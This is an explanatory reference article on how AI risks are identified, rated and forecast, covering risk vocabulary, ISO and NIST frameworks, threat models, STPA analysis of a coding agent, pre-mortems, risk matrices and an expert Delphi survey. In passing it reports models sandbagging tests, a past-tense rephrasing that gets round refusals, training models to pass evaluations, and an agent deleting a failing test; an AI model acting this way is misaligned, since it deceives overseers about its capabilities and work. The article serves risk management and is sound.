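# Risk assessment and early warning for AI: how risks are identified, rated and predicted before harm occurs

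## What does it mean to assess an AI system's risk before harm occurs?

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an artificial intelligence system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Developers assess their models before release, businesses assess the systems they buy, and governments use the results when they write rules. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, aviation and product safety, where engineers had to judge the danger of accidents that had never happened. General-purpose AI models are the hardest to assess because they can write text, produce software and operate a computer. This is especially true of frontier models, which are about as capable as the best that exist at the time.

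### The basic terms

A company might give a coding agent access to its systems. A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a computer with little supervision. In this example, the agent can change the company's code and has the passwords to the live database of customer orders.

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, here the agent's ability to run any command on live data. *Harm* is the damage itself. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A wiped database fits that definition, but a leak of customers' private messages fits it less well. Guidance written for AI tends to cover more kinds of harm. For example, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes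 threats to civil liberties among the possible negative impacts.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be, which depends heavily on whether it can be undone. The *Risk lexicon*, a glossary from the British product-safety regulator OPSS, quotes European product-safety guidelines that distinguish four levels of severity, partly by how far an injured person can recover. Similarly, a deleted database might disrupt a company for an afternoon if it has a good backup, but may put it out of business if it doesn't.

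*Likelihood* is how probable the harm is. ISO/IEC Guide 51 breaks it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent works 2,000 sessions a year with the live passwords, issues a destructive command in one session out of 10,000, and the backups fail one time in ten. Permanent loss then happens 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year, or about once in fifty years. The breakdown is useful because each factor can be reduced separately, by running fewer sessions with live passwords, making the agent more reliable, or testing the backups.

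*Risk* combines likelihood and severity. *Baseline risk* is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Human engineers delete databases too, and if they irrecoverably deleted one 0.01 times a year before the agent arrived, the agent has added 0.02 to a baseline of 0.01. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, some AI companies state the risk they will tolerate as an increase over the risk from existing models and other technologies. If every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, each increase may look small while the total risk keeps rising.

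*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. If the company removes the live passwords from nine in ten sessions, the agent's share falls from 0.02 to a residual 0.002 a year.

### Three questions

The most widely useful account of what an assessment must contain is older than modern AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote against the background of public disputes over nuclear reactors. They reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would follow? An answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. They defined the risk as that whole list, a "set of triplets":

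R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. For the coding agent a very short list, again with illustrative figures, might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent introduces a bug that halts sales for an hour | 0.5 | $20,000 | 0.521 |
| The agent deletes the live database and the backups fail | 0.02 | $500,000 | 0.021 |
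| An outsider tricks the agent into sending out the company's code and passwords | 0.001 | $10 million | 0.001 |

Probability multiplied by loss is $10,000 in every row, but the company can live with the bug every other year and might not survive the theft. This is why Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". Plotting the last column against the size of the loss gives what they called a risk curve, which contains information that is missing from its average. They also distinguished risk from hazard. Crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one, but the ocean is the same hazard in both cases. In their notation, a hazard is the list of scenarios and damages without their probabilities.

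Kaplan and Garrick distinguished *frequency*, the result of repeated trials, from *probability*, a number for someone's degree of confidence. They defined this number using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.02 expresses the confidence a person should have of drawing a coupon numbered 20 or lower. This definition makes it possible to assess a system with no accident record, but the answer depends on what the assessor knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox held a rattlesnake would have seen no risk in reaching into it, while those who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal.

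A critic can object that any list of scenarios is incomplete and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but replied that it applies equally to every alternative, including building nothing. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability, given that no unlisted scenario has occurred so far. For a reactor design that has operated for years, that record is real evidence that the probability is low. For an AI model released last month, it is very weak evidence, so the probability assigned to "other" has to stay large. The objection therefore need not apply equally to every alternative, since some lists can be less complete than others.

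### The stages of an assessment

Organisations that want a procedure as well as a definition usually start from ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition is from 2018, and ISO's *Risk management* page lists a replacement in draft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ISO 31000 process into five stages.

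In *planning*, the company with the coding agent decides which systems to assess, who could be harmed, and how much risk it will accept. It should set that limit before it has any results, since a limit chosen afterwards is easy to fit to them. In *identification*, it lists hazards, possible events and existing controls. In *analysis*, it estimates likelihood and consequences from tests, logs and expert judgement. In *evaluation*, it compares these estimates with its limits and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In *mitigation*, it reduces any unacceptable risk, then repeats the cycle. ISO 31000 uses the term "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation. Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation continue through all five stages.

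ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so even the chance that the agent finishes a project early is a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts only harm. Under ISO 31000, insurance is a way of "treating" risk, although it reimburses the company without recovering its customers' lost records. Guide 51 accepts only measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risks. It puts safe design first, protective devices second and instructions to users third, because protective devices can fail and people can ignore instructions. Following that order, the company would first ask whether the agent needs the live passwords, then block destructive commands, and then write a warning to staff. Guide 51 also requires attention to misuse that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict. Ziosi and colleagues follow ISO 31000 for structure and give Guide 51 priority for content, which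 seems right when the concern is injury to people outside the organisation.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, is close to a commentary on ISO 31000. It keeps the same clauses and the same definition of risk, which covers both good and bad effects, and adds advice where AI calls for it. It adds nothing to several general principles but more to the one on change over time, because AI systems may keep learning in use while customers' expectations and the law change. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the sources of risk listed in an annex include the level of automation and the complexity of the environment.

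NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and replaces the stages with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping corresponds roughly to planning and identification, measuring to analysis, and managing to evaluation and mitigation. Governing covers who is responsible and how the organisation makes decisions, and it applies throughout. NIST is revising the framework because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

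### What early warning adds

An assessment describes risk at one moment, while an early-warning system tracks how the risk changes. An early-warning system needs an indicator, a threshold, and a response that people can complete before the harm occurs. The company might track how often its agent attempts commands outside its permissions (the indicator). Above a certain rate (the threshold), it would take away the agent's live passwords and return the work to its engineers (the response).

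The time needed to respond is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the indicator doubles every four months, and the company depends on the agent so heavily that the handover would take six months. An alarm set at the dangerous level would be accurate but would sound too late for the handover. If growth is steady, the alarm must sound when the indicator reaches 2^(−6/4) of the dangerous level, or about 35 per cent. If the company measures the indicator only every two months, it may notice the crossing two months late, so the threshold has to drop to 25 per cent.

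### Why general-purpose AI is hard to assess

The coding agent is a fairly easy case because it does one job for one company on a known set of systems. Hospitals, banks and students may use the same underlying model, and so may people looking for flaws in software they want to attack. ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts with the likely users and the intended use, but nobody can list all of these for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards predate such models and address systems with narrow purposes. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

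Insurers can calculate the rate of car crashes from past crashes, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by general-purpose AI, so assessors depend on probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

The limited evidence available goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using work published before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished tasks of a day or more, so an early 2025 assessment of what an agent could do unsupervised no longer described them.

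Even current tests, when run before release, do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Some of the problem comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, which inflates its score. Models have also underperformed in experimental tests, a pattern known as sandbagging, which makes them look less capable than they are. Because tests can either overstate or understate a model's capability, an assessor cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

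A good benchmark score may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every situation. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when researchers put it in the past tense. The coding agent might pass hundreds of programming tests, none of which included a live database whose name made it look like a spare copy.

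Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

### How the idea entered AI policy

Much of the present approach goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. They asked developers to test whether a model is capable of contributing to such harm and whether it is inclined to. Their list of dangerous capabilities included attacking computer systems, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons and spreading copies of itself. They left out harm from incompetence,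 such as an agent deleting a database by mistake.

*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), published on Google DeepMind's website, describes a scheme with all the parts of a warning system. The indicator is a set of scores from earlier or smaller models. Tests should cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow progress towards a dangerous level. If the results are worrying, the developer can delay or pause training, change its methods, or train a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that some capabilities appear only in larger models. The scheme's weakness is that smaller models give no warning of these.

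Shevlane and colleagues also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this is a judgement of hazard, because it assumes misuse or misalignment without estimating how likely either is. Developers can therefore apply the rule without knowing how many people would try to misuse a model, which is useful when nobody knows. But tests of a model's capabilities, now called capability evaluations, cannot by themselves show how large the risk is. Shevlane and colleagues warned against trusting them too much, and noted that a developer could train a model to pass them, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.

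Governments met at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, and commissioned the series of reports that Bengio chairs. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Many of these frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Other new instruments were the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and a reporting framework from the G7 group of large economies. Most of these initiatives were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. There was no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable before it released a model, and there were too few incident reports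 to tell how much any of these measures had reduced the risk.

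## How do assessors find risks that have not happened yet?

Assessors can rate only the risks that somebody has thought of, so a risk missed at the identification stage is missed at every later stage too. For AI, they search mainly in four ways: they go through a catalogue of known risks, trace how a model could lead to a disaster, examine how people and software control each other, or imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it.

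### Catalogues

The AI Risk Repository is a public database from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it from existing lists of AI risks. Their searches produced 17,288 records, and software that learned from their choices helped them decide which to read and when to stop. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Many entries overlap because different authors often give the same risk different names.

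Slattery and colleagues organised the entries by trying to sort the risks into existing classifications and changing the categories until the risks fitted. One of the two resulting schemes sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. The other sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance and environmental harm.

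Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist. The company with the coding agent had listed only a bug, a deleted database and a theft by an outsider, and the checklist would add several more risks. Under privacy, the agent might copy customers' addresses into an error log that the whole staff can read. Under fraud, an employee might use the agent to issue false refunds. Under overreliance, engineers might approve its code without reading it. Under goals that conflict with human goals, an agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test.

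This is an easy way to find forgotten kinds of harm, but the entries are broad. The company could file the deleted database under "Lack of capability or robustness" and still not know how the deletion would happen or who could stop it. A catalogue also contains only what someone has already written down. The average source document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covered 20. Only 7 per cent dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting, which matters if the coding agent works alongside other agents. The search excluded non-English documents and those about a single sector, so a hospital would also need a specialist list. The Repository has no information on likelihood, severity or how one risk affects another, although experts have since rated risks using its categories.

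### Threat models

A threat model describes the steps by which an AI model could lead to harm, which a catalogue of risks leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help to cause it, or they can start with something a model can do and ask how that could lead to harm. The Forum recommends combining the two. Analysts work out the steps using expert surveys, workshops, forecasts, historical comparisons and exercises in which people act out a crisis.

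A finished threat model specifies who is acting, which tasks they must complete, which of the AI model's abilities they would use, and what other tools they need. For example, a criminal group with modest skills might need to find a weakness in a utility's software, get into its network and disrupt the service. The developer can design tests and safeguards for each step. A threat model can also start with a misaligned AI model and no human attacker, as in Anthropic's list of pathways to harm.

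Such detailed work is expensive, so developers have to choose which risks to study this way. The Forum lists four features that justify special treatment: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be very large, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen suddenly or be irreversible. The Forum reports growing agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

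The selection is sensible for catastrophes but leaves most of the MIT checklist to a developer's other policies. A harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on AI for important decisions, may be serious without being sudden. The credibility test is also hard to apply. The Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about possible paths and must avoid being too speculative, but an unprecedented risk will often look speculative. The choice of areas is open to dispute even within terrorism, where an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to hire specialists in conventional threats and treat those threats as about as important as CBRN ones.

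Misuse is also hard to anticipate because a frontier model's capabilities vary. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these depend on how people prompt the model and which tools they connect to it. A threat model may therefore miss a form of misuse that becomes possible only when somebody combines the model with a new tool.

### Unsafe control

Many accidents have no attacker and no broken part. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car-making, treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as an agent holding passwords that its task does not require. Analysts call these states "hazards", a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this reference. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running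 up. They check every instruction for four kinds of error and ask what could cause each one.

For the company with the coding agent, one such instruction is an engineer's order to pause the agent. An analysis might begin like this:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The engineer sees a deletion command but assumes the database team is dealing with it |
| The order itself causes harm | The engineer pauses the agent while it is moving customer orders, leaving half in each database |
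| The order comes too early or too late | The engineer receives the alert after the agent has deleted the database |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone has corrected its instructions |

An order to pause the agent might come late because an alert is stuck in a queue, a manager must approve every pause, or the engineer has seen too many false alarms. The agent may need only seconds to delete the database, so even a fast alert would help little. The better safeguard is to hold every destructive command until a person approves it. The MIT checklist would not have led the company to this safeguard, because it classifies harms and leaves out the timing of decisions. But an STPA diagram of the engineer and the agent could easily miss the false refunds.

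Older methods such as fault trees usually trace an accident to a failed component. In contrast, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes cases where a loss still occurs even though every component in a control loop works properly.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent working inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had monitoring, code review and restricted permissions. They identified eight dangerous states, including excess permissions, code that enters the company's systems without independent checking, and safeguards too weak for the model's abilities. They also examined how a safety team could shut the agent down too late. This could happen because, in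 their reconstruction, a person looks at flagged activity about half an hour after a session ends, and some sessions last a day.

They also used two related methods, one of which was to check whether published safety policies assign every responsibility to somebody. The policies named an executive who could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to reduce its use. The companies may have such a person, but an outsider cannot tell.

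They used the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for ways that ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. Staff may remove alerts that have never caught anything and grant more exceptions while the amount of code to review keeps growing, so that all the safeguards weaken at once. A new model may arrive overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may check only that the two agree. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems, because they arise in the organisation around it.

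Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that these problems occur in real companies. They deliberately did not rank the problems because there is too little public data on their frequency or consequences. They also say that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. FRAM is further limited by its assumption that people and systems are doing their best, which would not hold for a model trying to evade its monitors.

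The best evidence that STPA finds real problems comes from outside frontier AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, studied the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this is a judgement made in hindsight. Mylius found that AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. He proposes STPA partly to find what those discussions have missed. Nobody has yet published a trial in which one team uses STPA and another holds a workshop on the same AI system.

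### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that a project has failed or a disaster has happened, then works backwards to the decisions that allowed it. Asking why something went wrong, instead of whether it could, can make it easier for people to raise doubts about their own plans.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies the pre-mortem method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Co-author Stephen Casper explained in an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a "major" attack must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some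 frontier AI laws use similar thresholds.

Casper expects the attackers to use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. A developer that controls all access to its model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its answers and block suspicious users. The developer loses most of these options once people have their own copies, which they can also retrain to remove the refusals. Assessors who work backwards from the attack therefore arrive at the decision to release the model, which is made long before any terrorist is involved.

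Casper also says that open models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. If so, each advance in a closed model gives some warning of what people will soon be able to download. He is much less certain about when an attack might happen, and suggests that credible risks could arise within months or a year or two, if they haven't already.

The main weakness of a pre-mortem is that the group must choose the disaster first, so the method is better at finding neglected decisions than neglected kinds of disaster. A group that starts from terrorism will not find the risk of an agent deleting a database by mistake. The Belfer Center chose cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which already concern developers and government institutes, so its pre-mortem does little to answer the complaint about conventional threats.

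### Why no list is complete

An assessor could prove that a list of risks is complete only by comparing it with another list already known to be complete. This is true even when the assessor uses a systematic method. STPA analysts can check every instruction in their diagram against all four kinds of error, but if the diagram omits a contractor who also has the passwords to the live system, the analysis will omit that contractor too.

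One remedy is to have separate teams search the same system and compare their lists. Ecologists do something similar when they mark the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in the next. If one team finds n₁ risks, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams find 20 and 15 risks, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), but together they have found only 25, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all risks are equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same papers, they might share 14 risks instead. The estimate then falls to about 21, which is the number they have found together, so the list looks complete even though both teams may have missed the same risks.

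Real independence is hard to arrange in a small field. Casper, for instance, co-authored the MIT Repository, the Belfer Center pre-mortem and the review by Ziosi and colleagues. AI assistance could make the problem worse if every team asks the same model for ideas. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to produce about 250 accident scenarios and another to group them into about 30. They warn that such help can skew what analysts consider and does not guarantee full coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identifies further hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

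Open-ended testing can uncover risks that nobody would have thought to list. The company could build a copy of its systems with invented customers and ask testers to make the agent do damage in any way they like. They might discover that the agent mistakes the live database for a spare copy. But testers have only a few weeks to find problems that could emerge over years of use, and the test copy will differ from the real system in ways that may matter. Some developers also study how people use their models after release, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This can reveal uses that testers never imagined, though by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

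The remaining option is to include an explicit allowance for unlisted risks, which Kaplan and Garrick call the "other" category. If unlisted disasters occur at random and at a steady rate, a company that has gone T years without one can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/T a year. After one year, that limit is about three disasters a year. To show that the rate is below 0.02 a year, the earlier estimate for permanent loss of the database, the company would need about 150 years without a disaster.

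If a thousand companies used the same agent in similar ways and told each other about their accidents, they would gather that much experience in about eight weeks. A new version of the model would make much of the record out of date. The company should therefore spend part of its safety budget on measures that work whatever causes an accident, such as testing its backups and giving the agent fewer live passwords.

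## How are likelihood and severity rated?

Once a company has listed its risks, it must decide which to deal with first. Most assessors rate each risk for likelihood and severity separately, then combine the two ratings. They can use words, numbers or numerical ranges, and the choice can change which risk ranks highest.

### Words, grids and tiers

Two engineers might both call the loss of a database "unlikely" when one means a 1 per cent chance in a year and the other means 20 per cent. AI developers use such words too. Anthropic, for example, has rated overall risks from its models as "very low" or "low". A company can reduce the confusion by defining each word as a numerical range.

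With ranges for both likelihood and severity, it can draw a risk matrix, a grid with a rating in each cell. The company with the coding agent might draw this one for the bug, the deleted database and the theft on its first list:

| Chance in a year | Loss under $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Loss over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium (sales bug) | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium (deleted database) | High |
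| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium (stolen code and passwords) |

All three have the same expected loss and are rated "medium", but the ratings depend on where the company set the category boundaries. If the bottom row had covered everything under 3 per cent, the deleted database, at 2 per cent, would have been rated "low" even though the risk was the same.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer chooses in advance. A simple set of tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In the paper's example, society might accept an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95 per cent chance, and a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 per cent chance. Developers would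 classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and would not deploy it if they could not reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

### A scale for AI disasters

The top severity band in the company's matrix is "over $1 million", so the theft of a password file and a world war would get the same rating. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a much longer scale. It adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents by breaking them into chains of events. AI has too little accident data for exact probabilities, so assessors choose broad bands instead.

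There are six levels of severity. Each covers several kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage, unemployment and environmental damage:

| Level | Deaths, at least | An event of similar severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
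| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The gaps between levels widen as the scale rises. Level 2 starts about 20 times higher than level 1, and level 6 starts about 140 times higher than level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because they expect harm from AI to spread from one part of society to another.

Likelihood has nine levels, and most of them span a factor of ten. The highest covers everything more likely than 1 in 10, the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest level is for events less likely than one in a trillion, such as someone building a perpetual-motion machine. No level covers the chances between those two limits, such as one in a billion. Some of the everyday examples are also misplaced. Rolling a double six three times in a row is given as an example for the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but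 its chance is about 1 in 47,000, which belongs two levels lower.

To choose a level, assessors divide a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Suppose assessors are rating the risk that criminals use a model to attack an electricity company. They put the chance that the model can find and exploit the necessary flaws at 0.8, the chance that criminals then use it this way at 0.1, and the chance that they then cause a blackout that kills at least 20 people at 0.05. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or a 1 in 250 chance of a level 2 harm.

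Better monitoring of users would lower the second factor, and backup generators in hospitals would lower the third. Uncertainty builds up quickly when the factors are multiplied. If the second factor could be between 0.03 and 0.3 and the third between 0.01 and 0.2, the result could be between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 20, a range that overlaps three likelihood levels.

Assessors must also allow for repeated attempts. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of success and the criminals make 20 independent attempts, they have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the probability of the whole scenario rises from 0.4 per cent to about 5 per cent. The formula applies only to misuse, so for accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, assessors have to write out a different chain of steps.

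A spreadsheet then looks up each pair of severity and likelihood levels in a matrix and returns a risk level from 0 to 9. For each group of the system's features, it reports the highest level that any scenario received. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-supported estimate. Using the highest rating prevents lower ratings from masking a dangerous scenario, but it also means that a developer can get a lower score by considering fewer scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by requiring assessors to record how deep the assessment went. The first user tests used an early version of the spreadsheet, and the researchers left it to later studies to test whether different teams would reach similar ratings.

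### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split likelihood at 10 per cent and severity at $1 billion. A 9 per cent chance of losing $10 billion would be rated "medium", because its likelihood is low and its severity is high. An 11 per cent chance of losing $1.1 billion would be rated "high", because both are high. But the expected losses are $900 million and $121 million, so the risk rated "medium" is more than seven times as large.

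The error arises because the matrix records only which band a number falls in, so 9 and 11 per cent are rated a full step apart while $1.1 billion and $10 billion get the same rating. Cox found that such errors are most serious when worse outcomes are less likely, in which case a matrix can do worse than ranking the risks at random. AI risks usually fit this pattern, since small errors happen every day and disasters are rare.

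A finer grid reduces the problem of very different risks sharing a cell, but does not remove it. On the scale that Wisakanto and colleagues use, a 1 per cent chance of 40,000 deaths falls in the same cell as a nearly 10 per cent chance of almost 3.5 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 400 in the first case and nearly 350,000 in the second.

A matrix is also a poor guide to spending on safety. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of the $10 billion loss from 9 to 2 per cent. The expected loss falls by $700 million, but the matrix shows no improvement because the risk stays in the same cell.

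A matrix is still useful for a quick first sort if the risks differ by far more than the width of a cell and someone rechecks those near a boundary. It can also show a board of directors at a glance which risks the assessors consider rare but disastrous, which a single figure for expected loss would hide. When assessors have no numbers, a matrix with clear definitions is better than undefined words. But a company that already has a probability and a loss for each scenario should rank the risks by those figures and use the matrix only to illustrate the results.

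### What 272 experts expected

Estimates of likelihood and severity for many AI risks have little basis except expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own.

The researchers invited 826 people, found through their own database or colleagues' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries, although 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

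The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. They considered 24 risks, the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to the harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with sensible and cost-effective safeguards added.

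An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it met the threshold for any one of ten kinds of harm. The thresholds included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, and intangible harms on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the experts rated as most severe overall, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

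| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts expected every risk to be less severe with mitigations, but none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) were among the risks that stayed above 10 per cent. The ratings with and without mitigations are only loosely comparable, because the researchers did not specify the mitigations and the experts may have imagined very different policies.

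Individual experts disagreed a great deal, but the intervals in the table show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment. Some thought misalignment could be "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible in current systems. An average can hide this kind of split. If 80 out of 100 experts said 5 per cent and the other 20 said 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, even though none of them gave that figure.

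### Does the 10 per cent figure hold up?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and that these volunteers rated the risks they had chosen to work on. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

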